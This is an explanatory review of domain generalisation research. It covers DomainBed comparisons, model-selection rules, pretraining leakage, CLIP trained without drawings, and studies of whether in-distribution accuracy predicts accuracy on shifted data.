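To compare the methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software package that runs them all under the same conditions. The first version of their study covered nine methods and used 45,900 networks. The version published in 2021 covers fourteen, including ordinary training, and used 58,000. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for CORAL, the method with the highest average.

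| Dataset | Domains | What differs between domains | Ordinary | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 | How often a digit's colour matches its label | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 4 | Source of the photographs | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 4 | Style | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Office-Home | 4 | Style | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 | Camera-trap location | 46.1 | 47.6 |
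| DomainNet | 6 | Style | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| Average | | | 66.6 | 67.5 |

Every method started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and used the same data augmentation, except on the two sets of handwritten digits, where all methods used a smaller network and no augmentation. For each test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times, so their error bars reflect chance variation in both the search for settings and the training.

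The thirteen specialised methods include CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which Koh and colleagues also tested on Camelyon17-WILDS. MMD, DANN and CDANN, like CORAL, make the network's features similar across domains. VREx approximates IRM by evening out the errors across the training domains. MLDG trains the network on simulated changes of domain. ARM and MTL give the classifier a summary of the domain as an extra input. Mixup blends images from different domains, SagNet reduces the influence of style, and RSC hides the features that the network relies on most.

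Four of these methods averaged higher than ordinary training: CORAL (67.5%), SagNet (67.2%), Mixup (66.7%) and MLDG (66.7%). The other nine averaged lower. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. RSC scored 85.2% on PACS in DomainBed, slightly below ordinary training and below the 87.8% its inventors had reported.

The average somewhat understates the differences, because nearly all the methods tie on the two datasets of digits. Without them, CORAL's lead grows from 0.9 to 1.3 points. Many of the methods also add a penalty to ordinary training, and its weight can be set close to zero. A careful search over that weight will therefore tend to bring their results close to those of ordinary training, even if the penalty does harm.

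Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their result holds only for the setting they tested, and that better implementations of some methods might do better.

### Which model goes to the test?

After trying 20 combinations of settings, a researcher must choose one model to test. DomainBed offers three rules for this choice. Suppose the test domain is the sketches in PACS:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on them.
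- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains three models with each combination of settings, each on two of the three styles, and tests each on the style it did not see. The settings with the highest average accuracy are then used to train a model on all three styles.
- **Test-domain validation** chooses the model with the highest accuracy on a set of labelled sketches.

| Rule | Ordinary | CORAL | Mixup | IRM |
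|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.7 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 66.9 |

The choice of rule changes ordinary training's average by up to 5.5 points, far more than switching from ordinary training to CORAL does. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, CORAL leads ordinary training by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, although they write that no method leads by more than one point under any rule. But almost two-thirds of CORAL's lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where its scores varied most between repeats.

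Test-domain validation breaks the premise of domain generalisation because it uses labelled images from a domain that is supposed to be unseen. Anyone who had such images could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the advantage by considering only the final state of each training run, but test-domain validation still raised the average for ordinary training by 2.1 points. If a researcher used it to choose the specialised models but chose the ordinary one by training-domain validation, all thirteen specialised methods would appear to beat ordinary training.

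Test-domain validation can still show whether a search produced a good model that the other selection rules missed. In Colored MNIST, an extreme case, the shape of a digit predicts its label about 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour predicts the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third. A model that relies on colour therefore scores better on held-out images from the first two domains, although it will fail in the third. Leave-one-domain-out validation does not help, because colour still predicts the label when a model is trained on one of the first two domains and validated on the other.

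In the first version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training and IRM both scored about 10% in the third domain under either of these rules. With test-domain validation, ordinary training scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. IRM had produced a model that mostly ignored colour, but identifying it required labels from the third domain.

Even researchers who use training-domain validation can let the test domain influence the result, for example by narrowing the range of settings after seeing test scores. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each model on several unseen domains, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. They tried this on NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by background or conditions, such as grass, water or dim light. Using the test labels to choose settings raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when they chose separately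 for each of three test domains, and by 0.72 points when the same settings had to be used for all three.

### Leakage through pretraining

Information about a test domain can also reach a model through pretraining. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network worked better than retraining the whole network. Yu and colleagues found that the more closely a domain in Office-Home or PACS resembled ImageNet, the better retraining only the last layer generally did relative to retraining the whole network. A method could therefore score well by preserving what the network learned from ImageNet, even if it learned little from the training domains.

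Training every network from scratch would be the safest remedy, but most of these datasets are too small for that. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from images without labels. With a ResNet-50 pretrained this way using MoCo-v2, retraining the whole network on Office-Home gave 57.3% accuracy, while retraining only the last layer gave 43.4%. They take this reversal as a sign that less information had leaked.

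The reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem. A single layer usually performs worse with features learned without labels than with features learned with labels, whether or not the network was trained on images like those in the test. MoCo-v2 also learned from ImageNet photographs, so photographs are still a familiar style to the network.

Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods with different kinds of pretraining. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets for six of the methods. The last column is for a vision transformer, a different type of network, with self-supervised pretraining.

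| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, self-supervised | Transformer, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |

Among the ten methods, RSC rises from seventh place to second in both self-supervised columns. Fishr, which looks for properties that stay constant across domains, falls from third to eighth with the self-supervised ResNet-50, and SagNet falls from fourth to ninth. But with the transformer, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh, so the order of the methods in that range means little.

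The self-supervised rankings also agreed better with a ranking of networks trained from scratch, with rank correlations of about 0.6, compared with 0.26 for the ranking based on ImageNet labels. With only ten methods, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. These results are good evidence that rankings depend on pretraining, but weaker evidence that self-supervised pretraining gives the right ranking.

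### CLIP without drawings

The LAION-C study raised the concern that web-trained models have already seen blur and compression. The same concern applies to style, because CLIP's web training images include many sketches, cartoons and paintings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP from scratch on web images of a single style to test how well it recognises drawings when it has seen almost none.

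The researchers removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set a confidence threshold at which the classifiers were right about 98% of the time on validation images, and discarded any image that fell below it. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

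They also had to clean the test sets, because in several of them, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images belonged to the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets. All three training sets have the same number of images.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
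| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The middle row is the best evidence that the missing renditions caused the drop. LAION-Natural also lacks ambiguous images, such as collages, but adding renditions alone restored the accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, since most of the test sets have hundreds of classes. They also found that a model trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so the model does learn something about drawings from natural images. But LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions that the classifier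 missed, and these may have raised the 17.8%.

The loss of accuracy was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales and for other domains, but they did not test either.

### Images that pretraining had not learned

A model may have seen a style during pretraining without learning to recognise every object in it. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues therefore sorted test images by how well a CLIP model already matched them to their labels. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers. For an image $I$ and a caption $T$ such as "a photo of a dog", they calculated

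$$\text{alignment}(I, T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\;\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks before any further training. The score is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. Teterwak and colleagues removed images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few scoring above 0.4, which often contained the object's written name. They split the rest into two groups at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise sharply.

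They then trained CLIP with various methods on five DomainBed datasets, leaving out one domain at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column also includes the images left out of the split.

| Training | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary training | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
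| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CLIPood averages the retrained network's weights with those of the original CLIP and uses CLIP's text network to guide its predictions. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the original ones, and MPA averages the weights over the later part of training.

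Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. CLIPood made 47% fewer errors than ordinary training on the well-aligned images but only 19% fewer on the poorly aligned ones. However, poorly aligned images are also harder in general, often because they show small objects in busy scenes. Even a model trained on the test domain was 15 points less accurate on them, so dependence on pretraining explains only part of CLIPood's 27.6-point drop between the two groups.

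The specialised methods still helped on the poorly aligned images. CLIPood was 10 points more accurate there than ordinary training and 9 points more accurate than CLIP without further training.

Ordinary training lowered CLIP's overall accuracy from 71.5% to 65.5%. CLIPood's 12.6-point lead over ordinary training is therefore only a 6.6-point gain over CLIP without retraining. The ordinary training baseline may also have been weak, because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's inventors instead of searching equally hard for the best settings for every method. Gentler retraining might have lowered accuracy less.

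On PACS, CLIP scored 97.0% without seeing any of the training pictures, while a model trained on the test style scored 97.2%. This leaves almost no room for a method to show that it has learned anything from the other three styles. Terra Incognita is still hard for these models. CLIPood scored 58.5% on it, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on the test location.

### Video, sound and vibration

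Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input. They tested ordinary training and eight specialised methods on six datasets, training 7,402 networks in all. They ran every method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and used training-domain validation to choose among them. They trained the chosen version with two more random seeds and averaged the results.

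The table gives accuracy in per cent with more than one training domain, except for sentiment, where each model was trained on two datasets and tested on a third. The video tasks use pictures and sound.

| Task | Ordinary | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
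| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal. That is fair for sentiment, but not for motor faults, where MOOSA removed more than a quarter of the errors. However, comparing ordinary training with the best of eight methods in each row is unfair, because the best method can only be identified from the test scores. MBCD, for example, scored highest on kitchen actions but did worse than ordinary training on motor faults and sentiment.

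Three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, each had a higher average than ordinary training in all ten of the study's comparisons, which is a fairer test of whether any one method helps everywhere. The ten comparisons count each combination of video, sound and motion separately. MOOSA, which trains the network on additional tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, gained between 1 and 8 points. CMRF and JAT usually gained less.

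Adding a training domain can help more than using a better method. With video and sound from one kitchen, ordinary training averaged 51.3% on the other kitchens, and the best specialised method averaged 57.0%. Ordinary training on two kitchens reached 59.8%. Some of this gain may come from more data rather than more varied data.

The study also tested general-purpose models without further training. A large CLIP model recognised 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, 20 points more than MOOSA. On kitchen actions, the best general-purpose model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL from 2025, scored only 39.7%. Web pretraining seems to help much more when the new domain is a familiar visual style than when the task is unusual.

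### Where specialised methods help

SWAD has the most consistent record. It averages the network's weights over part of the training run, which tends to produce weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it beat ordinary training on all five datasets with each of the three kinds of pretraining, by 2.0 to 3.3 points on average. With CLIP, it led by 6.7 points.

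SWAD, CLIPood and MIRO do not use domain labels, so the most reliable gains on images come from averaging weights or staying close to a good pretrained network, not from comparing the training domains. CORAL, which does compare them, led in DomainBed, but it scored slightly below ordinary training when both used CLIP, and about 11 points below it on Camelyon17-WILDS. PACS and Camelyon17-WILDS may have too few training domains for such comparisons.

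Comparing domains can help when a misleading clue changes between them, as IRM's result on Colored MNIST shows. It is less clear how often the other datasets contain such a clue, and if they rarely do, they are a poor test of methods designed to ignore one. Developers can try weight averaging on almost any task, but to use a method like IRM they need a reason to expect that the clue will change between the training domains, and a way to choose the method's settings.

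### What to decide before the comparison

A fair comparison needs the same network and data augmentation for every method. On DomainBed's five non-digit datasets, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 58.0% to 63.3%, a gain four times the size of CORAL's lead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that an ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy on new domains depends mainly on its original ImageNet accuracy.

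Researchers should also fix the range of settings and the number of attempts, and check that the range suits each method. MMD had the lowest average in DomainBed, 3.3 points below ordinary training. About 2.5 of those points came from DomainNet, where it scored 23.4% with a standard error of 9.5. Yu and colleagues later found that the training loss did not fall when one of MMD's settings was kept in its original range. With a different range, longer training and self-supervised pretraining, MMD matched ordinary training on DomainNet at 39.3%. MMD probably came last in DomainBed mainly because its settings were poorly searched.

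All methods should use the same rule for choosing a model, and nobody should look at the test domain until that choice is final. Researchers who start from a pretrained model should report what data it was trained on, if they know, and its score before further training. Without that score, a method that only preserves CLIP's performance can appear to have improved it.

The comparison should also include the easiest practical alternative, labelling some data from the new domain. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, someone who wants to classify cartoons can label a few cartoons. On Camelyon17-WILDS, adding one labelled slide from the test hospital raised accuracy by about 12 points, more than any of the thirteen specialised methods gained on average in DomainBed.

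## Does accuracy on familiar data already predict accuracy on shifted data?

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that specialised methods rarely beat ordinary training on new domains, possibly because accuracy on new domains depends mostly on a model's general accuracy. If so, a benchmark of shifted data would rank models in nearly the same order as an ordinary test, and developers could often choose a model without the benchmark. Results from thousands of models support this for many shifts, but there are clear exceptions, and an average over a whole test set may hide more of them.

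### Straight lines across thousands of models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from modern image networks to older methods such as random forests and logistic regression. They tested each model on familiar and shifted data and plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one dot per model. For many shifts, the dots lay close to a rising straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

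The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale used for effective robustness. The probit scale converts an accuracy into a position on the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. Going from 84.1% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as going from 97.7% to 99.9%. This is reasonable because the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove.

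The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains. A value of 1 means every dot is on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
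| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | The fifth hospital | 0.40 |

On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. For example, a network trained on 2% of the CIFAR-10 images was less accurate on both test sets, by about the amounts the line predicts.

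Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but those retrained on camera-trap images followed a different line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without retraining also left the usual line. They lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but still lost some. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the new pictures being harder.

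### What a line implies

If models fall close to a rising line when their accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the benchmark ranks them much as ordinary accuracy does, and the most accurate model on familiar data is usually the best choice for the shifted data too. The benchmark still measures how much accuracy models lose, which can be a lot even when their ranking barely changes. It is also needed to find models that depart from the line, and effective robustness measures the size of that departure.

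A high $R^2$ over a wide range of models can mislead someone choosing between a few good ones. The line for CIFAR-10-C brightness explains 94% of the variation. If a developer considers only models whose accuracies on familiar data are spread a quarter as widely, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the line explains only about half of the variation among them. In the same case, the tighter line for ImageNetV2 would still explain about 94%.

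### Why accuracies might line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers, and the two classes form round clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. It also moves their centres by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers, with weights $\theta$,

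$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit conversion. The last term depends on how far the random direction lines up with the classifier's weights. With thousands of numbers per image, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen beforehand, so this term nearly vanishes and leaves a straight line. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. Both lose accuracy, but their order stays the same.

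The argument fails if the shift is not random with respect to the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the most harmful direction. A spurious correlation that reverses has a similar effect, because it changes the features that models have learned to use.

The model also predicts no line if the shift changes how the numbers vary together. Gaussian noise does this, because it is independent at each pixel while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. It is less clear why each corruption type gives a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

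### Why Camelyon17 has no clear line

On Camelyon17-WILDS, models with 95% accuracy on familiar patches ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the fifth hospital. Random seeds do not fully explain this spread. When Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten runs, $R^2$ was still only 0.39.

Stain colour seems to explain much more. Training with random colour changes raised $R^2$ to 0.77, and averaging those models over ten runs raised it to 0.95. But the colour changes also made all the models accurate on familiar patches, so the result may not hold for less accurate models. ImageNet pretraining did not help, with an $R^2$ of 0.05.

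The small number of slides may also contribute. Miller and colleagues imitated this by making CIFAR test sets from altered copies of cat and aeroplane pictures, varying the number of original pictures. Accuracies were much less closely correlated when the copies came from one or two pictures per class than when they came from hundreds. Repetition in the training data had much less effect.

Overlap between training and validation images is another possible cause. In an early version of the WILDS camera-trap dataset, the familiar test images included pictures from the same bursts as the training images. Pretrained networks all scored high on these near-copies, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely, so the dots formed an almost vertical line. The later version separates the familiar images by date and has a much clearer trend. In Camelyon17-WILDS, the ID validation patches still come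 from the same slides as the training patches and often share pixels with them.

### When better models do worse

On some datasets, accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported an example in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started from ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17-WILDS with different seeds. They kept each network's features fixed and trained new final layers on them, using ten more seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, longer training made the classifiers slightly more accurate on familiar patches and less accurate on patches from the new hospital.

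The differences on familiar patches were small, so the team also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range and made the pattern much clearer. For some networks, the two accuracies rose together up to a point, but then further gains on familiar patches came with losses at the new hospital. Some of those later gains may come from memorising tissue that the training and validation patches share.

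Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models compared. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the points formed a vertical band instead of downward slopes.

A simple example shows how the choice of models can decide the direction of the line. Suppose the shape of an animal gives the right answer for 80% of pictures everywhere. The background gives it for 90% of familiar pictures and 30% of shifted ones. Three models differ only in how often they go by the background:

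| Pictures judged by background | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 55% |
| All | 90% | 30% |

Here, better familiar accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy. Suppose that three other models all judge a fifth of the pictures by the background and the rest by shape, and that their shape judgements are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. Their familiar accuracies are 66%, 78% and 90%, and their shifted accuracies are 54%, 66% and 78%. The three models fall exactly on a rising line, although the background misleads all of them. A rising line therefore does not prove that models are free of spurious correlations, because they may all depend on the same one to about the same degree.

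Teney and colleagues found patterns of shifted accuracy falling as familiar accuracy rose on four of five further datasets, to varying degrees. On a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, stopping training when familiar accuracy was highest did not give the highest shifted accuracy.

A study that selects only the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data, as DomainBed does under training-domain validation, will miss this trade-off because it discards slightly less accurate models that would have done better on shifted data. The results do not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, though. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on Camelyon17-WILDS, which use knowledge about the task, beat all of their classifiers on both familiar and shifted data.

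### How wrong labels can reverse the line

Mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of site, such as an airport, was correlated with the region of the world. In one version of the data, they gave half of the images random label errors.

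| Training labels | Training | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Until the network fits every label | Rising |
| Half with errors | Until the network fits every label | Falling |
| Half with errors | Stopped early or otherwise limited | Rising, but weaker |

Higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data only when the networks had memorised the wrong labels. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the two accuracies rose together when there were few label errors, but one fell as the other rose when there were many.

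Sanyal and colleagues explain this with nuisance features, which are details of an image that have nothing to do with its label. The useful features in a mislabelled photo of an airport indicate "airport", so a network can fit the wrong label only by using something else, such as a particular patch of shadow. Each of these details has little effect on familiar images, but the errors can add up if a shift changes many of them at once.

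For a linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the probability that a shift makes it misclassify an image it had placed in the positive class:

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \ge 1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\left(\tau\gamma - C/n\right)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. $C$ is the largest score it gives any image, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the shift pushes against the weights on average, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift. The bound applies when $C$ is at most $n\tau\gamma$. If $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 20$, the classifier gets at least 22% of these images wrong after the shift when it uses 50 nuisance features, and at least 99% wrong when it uses 100.

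More training data may not improve accuracy on shifted data. In a simulation with label errors, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because larger sets contained more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

The satellite experiment had far more label errors than a carefully labelled dataset would, and the researchers had strengthened the link between region and label. It shows that this combination can reverse the line's slope, but not that it often does in practice. It also suggests that stopping training before the network fits all the labels is a simple precaution when some are unreliable.

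### Are the benchmarks testing the wrong shift?

Many domain generalisation methods try to stop models from using spurious correlations. A benchmark can reward these methods only if its shift makes those correlations harmful. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks don't meet this condition, and that ordinary training does so well on them because the spurious correlations remain useful after the shift.

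In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) state that a shift is suitable only if the link between the misleading feature and the label either reverses or becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

The word "sufficiently" matters. Suppose again that shape is right for 80% of pictures everywhere and that background is right for 90% of familiar ones. If background is right for 85% of the shifted pictures, a model that uses only background loses 5 points but still beats a model that uses only shape. The benchmark shows a drop in accuracy but still ranks the model that uses the shortcut higher. The shape model wins only if background is right for less than 80% of the shifted pictures.

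Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using photographs of cows on pasture and camels on sand. A model that relies on grass to recognise cows could still do well on photographs from a different farm, which would be a new domain, if the cows there also stood on grass. Testing it on photographs of camels on grass would expose that reliance.

Salaudeen and colleagues show that a shift which meets their conditions should not produce a strong positive correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy, so they treat accuracy on the line as a warning sign. By this criterion, ImageNetV2, the satellite images and the usual test domains of PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita are poor tests of whether a method removes spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang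 and colleagues (2025) measured correlations between the two accuracies of 0.81 for PACS, 0.95 for VLCS and 0.89 for Terra Incognita.

Colored MNIST passes because the link between colour and label reverses in its third domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the gap in accuracy between the worst domain and the typical one stayed large when another domain with the usual colour link was added, but became much smaller when the added domain had a reversed link.

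The warning sign can be wrong in both directions. A harmful shift can still produce a rising line if the models differ in skill but not in their use of the shortcut, as in the example with the three animal models. A benchmark without the line is not necessarily suitable, because Gaussian noise breaks the line on CIFAR-10-C without reversing any link between a feature and the label.

A benchmark can fail this criterion and still be useful. If background remains a good clue nearly everywhere people will use a model, a test that rewards relying on background will favour models suited to those places. The criticism applies only to using the benchmarks to judge methods for removing spurious correlations.

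### Searching for the images where better models fail

Even when accuracy on a whole test set rises with familiar accuracy, it may fall on some of the images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes OODSelect, a method for finding such images without any information about what they show. It has four steps:

1. **Train many models.** The researchers train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the usual training domains and measure each one's accuracy on familiar test data.
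2. **Record every answer.** They test the models on the shifted images and put the results in a matrix $Z$ with one row per model and one column per image. An entry is 1 if the model classified the image correctly and 0 if it did not.
3. **Search for a subset.** They fix the number of images, $S$, and look for the images on which higher familiar accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy.
4. **Check it on other models.** They use 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the last 20% to measure the final correlation.

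There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search instead gives each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(a^{\text{ID}}, a^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2, \qquad a_i^{s} = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

$a^{\text{ID}}$ lists the models' accuracies on familiar data, and $a^{s}$ lists their accuracies on the weighted images, both on the probit scale. The second part of the formula keeps the total weight close to $S$.

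The chest X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60 in the plotted results and −0.46 in the full list. The difference between those two negative values is well within the uncertainty.

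For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' ranking, so a few unusual models cannot dominate it.

| Test data | Subset size | Share of test set | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
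| Camelyon17, "Hospital 5" | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, "Hospital 4" | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, which is true for chest X-rays and online comments but not for the PACS subset or the larger of the two Camelyon17 subsets. In those two subsets, models that rank higher on familiar data still tend slightly to rank higher on shifted data, so a few unusual models probably cause the negative correlation. If both the ordinary and the rank correlation must be −0.3 or lower, the largest subset for "Hospital 5" shrinks from 41% of the patches to 10%, and the one for PACS shrinks to 20 pictures.

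The Camelyon17 rows also seem to come from different hospitals than the standard tests. Their two sets have 129,838 and 146,722 patches, while the held-out hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS have 34,904 and 85,054. This may be one reason the full sets show much stronger correlations than Miller and colleagues found.

### How much does the search prove?

A researcher who searches for images on which better models fail will find some. Suppose a weak model gets 70 of 100 images right and a strong one gets 75. Both are right on 55, only the weak model is right on 15, and only the strong one is right on 20. If the researcher removes those 20, the weak model leads by 70 to 55 on the remaining 80 images. So even when a subset covers most of the test set, the weak model can lead on it just because of which images the researcher removed.

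The separate test models are the best answer to this objection. A reversal caused by chance mistakes in one group of models would disappear in another group, but for most of the datasets it remained. The models in both groups often had similar designs, so Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the search on some families of networks and tested the result on others. The correlations changed in strength, but the chest X-ray subsets still showed a reversal.

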